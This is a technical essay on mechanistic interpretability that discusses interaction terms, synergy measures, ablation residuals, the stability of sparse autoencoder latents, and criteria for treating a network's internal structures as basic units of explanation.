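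The order of a mechanism also depends on which variables and states one considers. Pérez-Reche gives the example of three spins, each +1 or −1, whose values must add up to 1. Exactly one of them is then −1, so their product is always −1, and a three-way term in the energy becomes a constant. Leaving out a variable can instead create an apparent group interaction among the rest. A researcher who records only attention heads could see such an interaction if the heads interact through an MLP.

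More synergy does not necessarily mean a stronger group mechanism, either. In systems with both pairwise and group interactions, *Synergistic signatures of group mechanisms in higher-order systems* (2024) found that synergy depended in a complex, nonlinear way on the balance between the two.

### Implications that hold under stated conditions

If two cyclic variables A and B vary independently and uniformly, anything that depends only on their difference lies entirely in the interaction term. Averaging over either variable removes the difference, as it removed the interval in the calendar study, so both single-factor terms are zero.

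Both conditions are necessary. On an ordinary number line, B − A is the sum of B and −A, so it is additive. On a cycle with two values, the difference is the exclusive-or. If A is not uniform but is 1 in 90% of cases, and B is equally likely to be 0 or 1, then B alone predicts the exclusive-or 90% of the time, and 64% of the variation moves into B's single-factor term. The converse is false because an interaction term can depend on two months in ways unrelated to their difference, so Arora and colleagues needed the mode fraction.

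A non-zero joint-ablation residual can prove that a later step is nonlinear. If two components write vectors p and q to the residual stream x, and everything after that point is affine, the output is Wx + c. Removing p then subtracts Wp from the output, removing q subtracts Wq, and removing both subtracts W(p + q) = Wp + Wq, so the joint-ablation residual is zero.

This proof requires that neither component reads what the other writes. Suppose one component writes 1, a second component copies it, and the output is the copy. Removing either component or both lowers the output by 1, so the residual is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, although every step is linear. Two heads in the same layer meet the condition, but a head and a later MLP may not. Khemais similarly finds that, in a single transformer block, an interaction term vanishes when one removes only the MLP, but not in general. Even when the proof applies,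 the nonlinear step may be an uninteresting one, such as the final normalisation or the conversion of scores into probabilities.

Synergy between two units implies that each has a causal effect on the output if a researcher set the units to independent random values. In PID with the output as the target, the second unit adds U₂ + S of information once the first is known, where U₂ is the second unit's unique information and S is the synergy. If S is positive and no term is negative, this sum is positive, so changing the second unit must change the output for at least one value of the first. The same argument applies to the first unit. It doesn't apply to passively recorded activity, where a common cause could produce the synergy.

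Other inferences need a premise that is easy to overlook. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tests whether a language model has one store of facts that serves every task. The test assumes that a single store would make the log probability of a correct answer the sum of a term for the fact and a term for the task. It found a significant interaction between fact and task. The interaction's share of the variation rose from about 4% to 10% during the first stage of pretraining and was 21–23% in models that had also gone through post-training.

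The result counts against the additive model, but a single store could also produce an interaction. Suppose a model stores one fact twice as strongly as another, and one task depends on the store twice as much as another task does. The four scores could then be 1, 2, 2 and 4, which have a contrast of 1. To infer separate stores, one must also assume that every task depends on the store in a way that leaves the scores additive.

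### What each claim requires

| Claim | What is measured | Reference or target needed | Null model | What would refute it | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representational non-additivity | Interaction term of an activation | Factors, their frequencies and a scale | Untrained network, shuffled labels | The separate contributions add up, within noise | Learning, meaning or use |
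| Joint dependence of outputs | Interaction contrast or Harsanyi interaction of a score | Masking value and output scale | Additive model of the same score | The inputs' effects add up on that scale | Where or how the network combines the inputs |
| Synergy | PID term or O-information | Parts and, for PID, a target and a redundancy function | Shuffled recordings, random systems | One part carries everything that the parts carry together | A non-additive mechanism or use |
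| Prediction by a large-scale variable | Unique information or Ψ; in Hoel's theory, effective information | Parts or levels, a time step and, for Hoel, a distribution of interventions | Parts taken from unrelated runs | One part predicts the future equally well; for Hoel, no coarse description scores higher | That the variable causes its own future, if the data are only observed |
| Semantic relevance | Match with labels on new examples | A meaning stated in advance | Control task, untrained network | The structure does not follow the labels on new examples | That the network uses the structure |
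| Causal efficacy | Change in behaviour after an intervention | A behaviour and a replacement value | Random components matched for layer and size | The behaviour stays the same, even with possible backups removed | What the structure contributes |
| Causal interaction | Joint-ablation residual | Two components, a replacement value and an output scale | Additive prediction from single removals | The residual is zero, within noise | Which mechanism links the components |

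A null model for synergy has to account for how common synergy is. Liardi and colleagues calculate that synergy dominates in about 63% of all possible correlation patterns among three Gaussian variables. They also fitted models with only pairwise interactions to data with higher-order structure. These models reproduced the means and covariances to within about 1% on average but underestimated the synergy, so a low estimate can mislead too. Riedl and Rosas recommend first testing a method on cases with known answers, such as copied bits and exclusive-or.

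Ablating a head can show that it is specific to one task only if the model can also do the comparison task. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) tested GPT-2 Small on copying, where the model's accuracy was 99.5%, and on arithmetic, where it was 0.0%. No ablation can lower a score of zero, so even a head that the model needs for every task would look specific to copying. Five heads chosen on one set of prompts had larger effects on new prompts than random heads or heads from the same layers, but the evidence that they were specific to copying was not robust.

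The same study compared two ways of setting a head to zero. The corrected version acts before the layer's output projection, the step that mixes the heads' results. The head effects measured with the two versions had a correlation of only 0.06, and the two lists of the five most important heads had none in common.

### Can synergy organise the other claims?

The proposal by Riedl and Rosas to base claims of emergence on synergy connects several of the results. It explains why exact copies of a unit add no information, and it covers both the exclusive-or and the parity that predicts its own future. A causally emergent variable, as Rosas and colleagues defined it in 2020, exists if and only if the parts have synergy about their joint future.

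However, an additive function can have more synergy than a non-additive one. One measure of synergy that Riedl and Rosas describe is the most information that a message could give about the target while giving none about either source alone. For two independent fair bits, the best such message is whether the bits match. For the conjunction ab, which is non-additive, this message reduces the uncertainty about the target from 0.81 bits to 0.50, so the synergy is 0.31 bits. For the sum a + b, it reduces the uncertainty from 1.5 bits to 0.50, so the synergy is 1 bit.

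No PID definition with nonnegative terms would reverse this order, because under any such definition the conjunction has at most 0.50 bits of synergy and the sum has at least 0.50. The synergy in a sum also depends on its weights. If one weight is doubled, the value of 2a + b determines both a and b, so by Bertschinger and colleagues' definition each source contributes 1 bit of unique information and there is no synergy.

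Causal efficacy does not fit the proposal either, because the single linear feature has an effect but no synergy, and the unread pair is synergistic but has no effect. A defender could calculate all the PID terms from interventions, with the output as the target. The linear feature would then have unique information about the output, and the unread pair would have no information about it of any type. But then the interventions would establish the causal claim, and synergy would be only one of the terms that describe it. Riedl and Rosas themselves warn that synergy in observed data is not the same as synergy under intervention.

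The perfectly dormant backups that Gong and colleagues describe are harder to identify from synergy. If a backup and an irrelevant unit have the same activations in the intact model, any synergy calculated from those activations must be the same for both, even though only the backup matters once the main components are removed.

Harsanyi interactions, Jansma's semantic synergy, the interaction terms for removed heads and the terms of PID all come from Möbius inversion, but they divide different quantities into contributions. Harsanyi interactions divide an output, semantic synergy an embedding, the terms for removed heads the effect of an ablation, and the terms of PID an amount of information. When masking sets an input to 0, the Harsanyi interaction of a and b is 1 for their conjunction and 0 for their sum, even though the sum has more synergy.

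Synergy and use don't imply each other, but they could still be correlated in trained networks. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues provide the best evidence that they are, although their experiments did not separate the effect of a head's synergy from the effect of its depth.

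## What would make an internal structure a basic unit of explanation

A scientific primitive is a unit that scientists treat as basic when they state generalisations and explanations at a given level. Interpretability researchers have no agreed definition of a basic unit, so the analysis below uses this one as a working definition. A primitive can have smaller parts. For example, the heart is made of cells, but physiologists treat it as a basic unit when they explain blood pressure because they can state how its output affects pressure without following each cell.

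A structure can be detectable, meaningful and causally effective without being a good basic unit. Suppose a network stores two independent bits, a and b, in two hidden units, and its output is 2a. We can describe the hidden units by their sum, s = a + b, and their difference, d = a − b. A probe can read s and d perfectly, and each has a meaning that anyone could state in advance: s is the number of bits that are 1, and d shows which bit is larger. The output equals s + d, so changing either while holding the other fixed changes the output. Both s and d therefore pass all three tests, but an explanation based on them needs two quantities to account for an output that depends only on a.

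Six further criteria help to rule out such cases. Each has a test, and researchers know of structures that fail it.

### Whether the method returns one decomposition

Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data determine its parameters uniquely. A method for decomposing a network passes a similar test if all the decompositions that score equally well by its own standard differ only in harmless ways, such as the order or scale of the units.

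Circuits can fail this test. A circuit is a set of connected components that reproduces a behaviour, and its error is how much its predictions differ from the full model's. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues found several circuits with zero error for the same behaviour, and several valid interpretations of a single circuit. When they started from candidate algorithms instead, several algorithms matched the network with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. One algorithm could also match several subspaces of the activations equally well.

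This can happen when a network has backup components, because a circuit that keeps either a component or its backup reproduces the output. The two circuits are the same size, so looking for the smallest one doesn't decide between them.

### Stability across seeds, data and methods

In a 1981 essay, Wimsatt called a thing robust if people can detect, measure or derive it in several independent ways. If two independent methods each give a false result 10% of the time, both are wrong together only 1% of the time. But if they share a faulty assumption, they may be wrong together as much as 10% of the time. Wimsatt warned that agreement between methods that are not really independent can be illusory.

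Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, tested one kind of robustness by training 96 SAEs on the same activations from GPT-2. The SAEs differed only in their random starting weights, and each had 16,384 latents, with 64 active on any token. A latent counted as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a latent whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7, an angle of at most about 46 degrees. Random directions in 768 dimensions almost never come that close.

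About 52% of the latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5% of them. Removing unstable latents harmed the model's predictions less than removing stable ones, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents to allow for how rarely they were active. The unstable latents also responded more often to superficial properties of the text. Automatically generated descriptions mentioned a substring for 39% of them, compared with 11% of the stable ones.

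Although individual unstable latents rarely recurred from one SAE to another, the space they spanned was similar. An experiment on artificial data suggests why. The data contained 80 features pointing in general directions in 32 dimensions and another 20 that all lay in one plane. SAEs found the 80 in nearly every run, but latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Different SAEs seem to divide the same plane into different latents.

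The recurring space is not yet a good replacement for the latents. In GPT-2, the unstable latents had an effective dimension of roughly 460, about 60% of the 768 available. A subspace that large contains on average 60% of a random vector's squared length, so only agreement beyond that level is evidence of shared structure. A space of several hundred dimensions also can't represent a single concept. The study tests only one form of stability, since all the SAEs received the same activations in the same order.

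Testing for stability can reveal failures that are easy to miss when the labels look plausible. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, but automatic descriptions of the latents could still score well. Stability is not enough on its own, though, because a method that always returned the same arbitrary answer would be perfectly stable. SAEs of an older type, which penalise the total activity of the latents, had under 1% unstable latents but accounted for only 83–86% of the variation in the activations, compared with 89% for the main type.

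### Independence from the measuring choice

A basic unit should stay the same when researchers make different but reasonable choices. Harsanyi interactions change with the masking value, and the synergy in an exclusive-or disappears when one describes the two sources differently. For SAEs, the number of latents is an important choice.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic. A complete set includes every necessary feature, and an atomic set has no units that divide into smaller ones. They compared SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents on GPT-2 Small, and two SAEs on the larger Gemma 2 2B.

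To test completeness, they added latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If this improved the reconstruction, the smaller SAE had missed something. Of the 1,536 latents in their second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart among the smallest SAE's 768. One of these was active on the phrase "make sure". On inputs that activated it, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than on other inputs, compared with 0.29 higher for the larger SAE.

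Leask and colleagues tested whether latents are atomic by training a "meta-SAE" on the directions of 49,152 latents, which expressed each direction as a sum of about four out of 2,304 meta-latents. The latent for Albert Einstein split into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, a language model picked the correct latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

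The evidence that latents are not atomic is weaker than the evidence that SAEs are incomplete, because the meta-SAE accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions. The other 45% could include a part specific to Einstein. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and they recommend choosing an SAE's size to suit the task.

### A specified role beyond a bare effect

Carl Craver, a philosopher of neuroscience, proposed a test in 2007, called mutual manipulability, for whether a part belongs to a mechanism. Changing the part should change what the mechanism does, and making the mechanism do something different should change the part. For example, damage to the hippocampus impairs a rat's spatial memory, and putting the rat in a maze changes activity in the hippocampus.

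Researchers can carry out the second half of the test in a network by changing the task. In the calendar study, for example, the three-way term grew only when the model had to infer an interval. Critics of Craver's account object that nobody can change a mechanism's behaviour without changing some of its parts, so the second half is not a separate intervention in the usual sense.

A part can also pass both halves of the test without having a specific role. Changing how a layer normalises its input alters the model's answers, and changing the prompt alters the normalisation factor, but normalisation supports every task the model performs. Showing that a part has a specific role therefore requires specific predictions of the kind Hu and colleagues recommend, whereas many ablation studies report only that accuracy fell.

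### Economy against a simpler unit

Daniel Dennett argued in *Real Patterns* (1991) that a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than a full listing. For example, listing every cell of a 225-cell Game of Life grid for 100 steps takes 22,500 bits. If the grid's opposite edges join and it contains only a glider, about 12 bits can specify the starting state, because the glider has 225 possible positions, four phases and four directions of travel. A simple rule then gives every later state. Dennett also accepted that the same data can contain several real patterns, some with shorter descriptions and others with fewer errors.

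In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) connect understanding with compression but point out that a zip file is shorter than the original and no easier to understand. Compression is therefore at best one of several requirements for a basic unit of explanation.

The number of active latents is a poor measure of how economical a description is. Leask and colleagues give an example with three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six latents, one for each colour and each shape, so a blue square activates two. A larger SAE can use nine, one for each combination. Training for sparsity favours the larger SAE because it needs only one active latent. But choosing one of nine combinations takes log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits, the same as choosing a colour and a shape separately, and the larger SAE has three more directions to store. With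 ten colours and ten shapes, the larger SAE would need 100 directions instead of 20.

A fair test compares descriptions of the same length. For the SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues mainly studied, specifying which 64 of the 16,384 latents are active takes about 600 bits, and recording their activities at 8 bits each takes 512 more. With the same 1,112 bits, one could record 139 ordinary coordinates at 8 bits each, for example along the directions in which activations vary most. Leaving aside the bits needed to store the directions themselves, the SAE is more efficient only if it reconstructs the activation better than those 139 coordinates do.

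Language gives a harder case, because adding one vector per word can't distinguish "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats". One solution is a separate vector for every word in every grammatical role, which requires 100,000 vectors for 10,000 words and ten roles. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, instead test a formula with one vector f for each "filler", such as a word, and one vector r for each role:

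W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b.

The symbol ⊗ stands for the table of products of every entry of f with every entry of r. These tables are summed, and a single linear map, given by W and b, turns the sum into an activation. For the same example, the formula needs only 10,010 filler and role vectors, plus the shared map. In functional ANOVA terms, the products allow an interaction between word and role.

The researchers found that the formula closely approximated representations in seven language models. Replacing a network's own representations with the formula's left its behaviour largely unchanged. When they edited a sentence's representation to move the word "clever" from the doctor to the lawyer, the network behaved as if it had read the sentence with the clever lawyer. The formula still worked when a word such as "scientist" appeared in a role it had never occupied in the data used for fitting. A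 list of separate vectors for each pairing of word and role would have had no entry for the new combination. The method needs a list of fillers and roles in advance, so its success supports the chosen list but doesn't rule out that another would work as well.

### Generalisations that carry to new tasks and models

Psychologists have faced a similar problem with traits such as anxiety, for which no single measurement is definitive. In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued that a test of such a trait gains support when its scores relate to other observations as a theory predicts. They called the set of predicted relations a nomological network. When a prediction fails, the test, the theory or the experiment may be at fault.

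A latent for negated praise could gain support in the same way. It should respond to "hardly brilliant", removing it should make the model treat "not good" more favourably, and a similar latent should have the same function in other models. One successful prediction is weak evidence, but a latent that passed all three tests would help us state generalisations.

Different models do not always use the same circuit for the same problem. Earlier researchers found that GPT-2 and Pythia models use different circuits for the problem about Mary and John. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) introduces a way to compare models without first describing their algorithms. The method alters components outside a model's circuit to produce variants that should still use the same algorithm. The score is near 1 if a second model's activations are as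 close to the variants' activations as the original model's are, and 0 if the original model's are always closer.

They first tested this on hand-built transformers that check whether ten numbers include each of 1 to 10 exactly once. The score averaged 0.43 among four sorting methods and 0.01 between these and two counting methods. On the problem about names, it averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two model families and 0.13 between them. This agrees with the earlier work on circuits, but models in one family also share a design and much of their training, which could make their activations similar even if their algorithms differed.

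### Matching each claim to its evidence

Hu and colleagues organise the steps from an observation to a mechanism into five principles. They begin with the warning that every inference depends on how one measures, then recommend the following:

1. Treat the choice of object as a hypothesis. Researchers tend to assume that a behaviour is organised at the level where their method found something. In the prefrontal cortex, experimenters could still decode task variables from a population of neurons after excluding those that were individually selective.
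2. Distinguish information that is represented from information that is used. Experimenters can decode an object's category across much of the human visual system, but only some of these signals predict how people categorise the object.
3. Distinguish causal relevance from causal role, as the different explanations for a failed calendar problem illustrate.
4. Distinguish the roles of parts from their organisation, meaning how the roles depend on one another.
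5. Look for what stays the same across conditions, then reconsider the original choice of object.

An experiment on mice illustrates the fourth principle. When experimenters briefly silenced a movement-planning area in one hemisphere, its activity recovered quickly. When they silenced it in both hemispheres, activity had not recovered by the time the mouse had to move. Either hemisphere can apparently maintain the plan and restore the other. Silencing only one would not have revealed this, just as removing one attention head may not reveal its backup.

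The fifth principle has researchers repeat the process with each new candidate. If latents vary between runs but their subspace does not, the subspace becomes the next candidate, and researchers have to ask again whether the model uses it and for what. Hu and colleagues cite the work of Gerasimov and colleagues as an example. They also cite studies in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly constant during training while the components that carried it out changed. None of the five principles requires a comparison with a simpler unit, so a researcher could follow them all and still choose a unit that is more complex than necessary.

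Joshi and colleagues compare what researchers claim with what they have shown. They use Judea Pearl's three levels of causal questions: whether two things vary together, whether changing one changes the other, and what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence at one level does not support a claim at a higher one. Researchers often describe the directions an SAE finds as the model's own unique set of concepts, but showing that these directions rebuild activations well is only first-level evidence. If removing a circuit changes the model's behaviour, that is only second-level evidence.

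Running the same prompt through a network again with an altered activation shows what that particular edit would have done. We can reach the third level for a concept, and say what would have happened if the concept had been different, only if we know that the edit changes the concept and nothing else.

Joshi and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state the exact quantity they want to know, which interventions they allow, and which hypotheses the evidence can't tell apart. For example, if an experiment can't distinguish between several sets of axes for a plane, it identifies only the plane, and a claim about one axis needs another kind of intervention.

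### Units that only need to be useful

Some researchers consider the search for basic units a poor use of time. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's mechanistic interpretability team had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks. The team now chooses problems that matter for making advanced AI safe and measures progress on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for those problems. It recommends trying simple methods first, such as prompting, probing and reading a model's written reasoning, and developing more complex ones only if these fail. It still supports exploratory work, but with a time limit and a proxy task to validate the results.

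On this view, a unit only has to be useful for a stated task. A team that wants to detect harmful requests can use any direction that detects them reliably, even if ten others would work equally well. The advice from Leask and colleagues to fit an SAE's size to the task follows the same reasoning.

A blog post, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, argues that the pragmatic approach will crowd out understanding. The approach judges work on a network's internals against methods that ignore the internals and so take less effort. Work on internals then survives only if it beats those methods, whether or not it helps anyone learn how the network operates. A reader commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* added that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had formulated them.

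The example of Newton and Darwin shows that research can be valuable without a known benefit, but it doesn't show that research on basic units will be. Joshi and colleagues raise a more specific problem, which is that a method's success on a proxy task does not show when it will keep working. A direction may detect harmful requests in the test set because they share a writing style, and fail on requests in a different style. Criteria such as a specified role and successful predictions in new models are meant to find such failures early.

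Pragmatists could reply that a more varied proxy task would find them too. Researchers could test this by choosing one set of units for performance on a proxy task and another for stability and role, then comparing the two sets on tasks that weren't used to choose either. If the first set did as well as the second, the stability and role criteria would have little practical value, though they could still matter to someone who wants to explain the network.

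### Different questions, different units

Pluralists accept that researchers need good units but deny that one set must serve every purpose. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) draw on Craver's work on levels of mechanism to criticise the assumption of a "One True Decomposition". Neuroscientists can treat a neuron's firing as a simple activity when they explain a circuit, then explain the firing by the opening and closing of ion channels, and neither level is the only real one. Williams and colleagues think researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

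When a latent for a broad topic splits into several narrower ones in a larger SAE, the split is evidence against a unique set of units. A pluralist can accept both the broad latent and the narrow ones, because the broad one may be better for predicting a text's subject and the narrow ones for predicting its next word. Williams and colleagues also distinguish a representation's vehicle, such as a direction in the activations, from its content, which is what it represents. Two SAEs can use different vehicles for the same content, so unstable directions do not by themselves show that the content is unstable.

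Researchers already use very different units. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey, describes work from the 1990s that sorted the activations of recurrent networks into a few states and described the networks' decisions as moves between those states. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, want a "learning mechanics" that would deliberately leave out most detail. Its main quantities would be large-scale statistics of training, such as a network's error on new data. They compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and they expect each to help the other.

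Ayonrinde and Jaburi are less pluralist. They hold that a trained network's internal computations contain an implicit explanation of its behaviour, which researchers can extract. An explanation is faithful in their sense if the intermediate steps it describes closely match the network's activations at each layer, as well as its outputs. This rules out many false accounts, including any algorithm that gives the right answer by the wrong steps, but it doesn't determine the units. In the network that stores a and b, an account in terms of s and d also reproduces every activation exactly, because you can calculate either pair from the other. Preferring a and b requires another criterion, such as economy.

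Even under pluralism, some decompositions are unacceptable. A unit that changes with the random seed is unhelpful for both narrow and broad questions, unless the question is about that particular SAE. We can therefore apply the six criteria separately to each question.

### Four candidates

The table applies the criteria to four structures. "Met" means the evidence supports the claim that the structure meets the criterion, at least in the cases studied, and "unmet" means the evidence counts against it. "Untested" means the experiment hasn't been done or lacked an important control.

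| Criterion | SAE latents | Harsanyi interactions | Synergistic core | Three-way month term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One decomposition | Unmet | Met | Unmet | Met |
| Stability across seeds, data and methods | Unmet | Unmet | Untested | Untested |
| Independence from the measuring choice | Unmet | Unmet | Unmet | Unmet |
| Specified role | Untested | Unmet | Untested | Met |
| Economy against a simpler unit | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
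| Generalisations that carry over | Untested | Untested | Met | Met |

The marks for SAE latents apply to latents as a class. About half of the latents in Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment were stable across seeds, and some may well meet the other criteria. Experiments that change a latent usually show that it affects the output but don't identify an operation it performs. The split between stable and unstable latents recurred in GPT-2, Gemma-2 and Pythia models, but this is a generalisation about SAEs, not about how the models work.

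Harsanyi interactions have a unique solution for a given choice of inputs, output and masking value, but the later version with both AND and OR interactions does not. The interactions do not meet the stability criterion, because most of the effect of sixth-order interactions failed to recur in a network trained on different data. Nor do they meet the criterion of having a role in the network's computation, because networks with different internal steps can have identical interactions. The finding that high-order interactions generalise less well might hold for many networks, but noise could also produce it.

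One hundred interactions can reproduce 1,024 outputs, which is impressively economical compared with listing every output. An ordinary model with a constant, ten single effects and 45 pairwise effects would be simpler, with only 56 numbers. If that model fitted nearly as well, most of the higher-order interactions would be unnecessary.

The synergistic core has no definite boundary. The team that discovered it ranked the heads, then used the top quarter in one experiment and the top half in another. Its location also changed when a second team treated whole layers as the parts. Because the two teams shared a method, their agreement is not independent confirmation in Wimsatt's sense. The general pattern of more synergistic heads in the middle holds across several model families. But a simpler unit, the middle layers, could explain the effects on behaviour, since neither team fully controlled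 for depth.

The three-way month term has the clearest role, because changing it moves the answer to a predicted month. The order of effects, in which this term follows the interval, also recurred across models and subjects. The term is calculated with one formula that uses no random seeds, and results were consistent across ten variations of the prompts. But no independent method has yet recovered the term.

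Even so, whether the term is "three-way" depends on how we describe the prompt. Arora and colleagues chose the three months, A, B and C, as factors. We could instead choose the first month A, the interval γ and the third month C, which also vary independently. The answer is C + γ, so the term that encodes it would then be two-way. The term for the interval would become single-factor, and the term for the second month, B = A + γ, would change from single-factor to two-way.

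The part of the activation that encodes the answer is a better candidate for a basic unit than the whole three-way term because it stays the same under both descriptions. It is also simpler, since it needs only one vector for each of the twelve possible answers. Researchers could test whether it is enough by replacing the full three-way term with those twelve vectors and checking whether the model remains as accurate.
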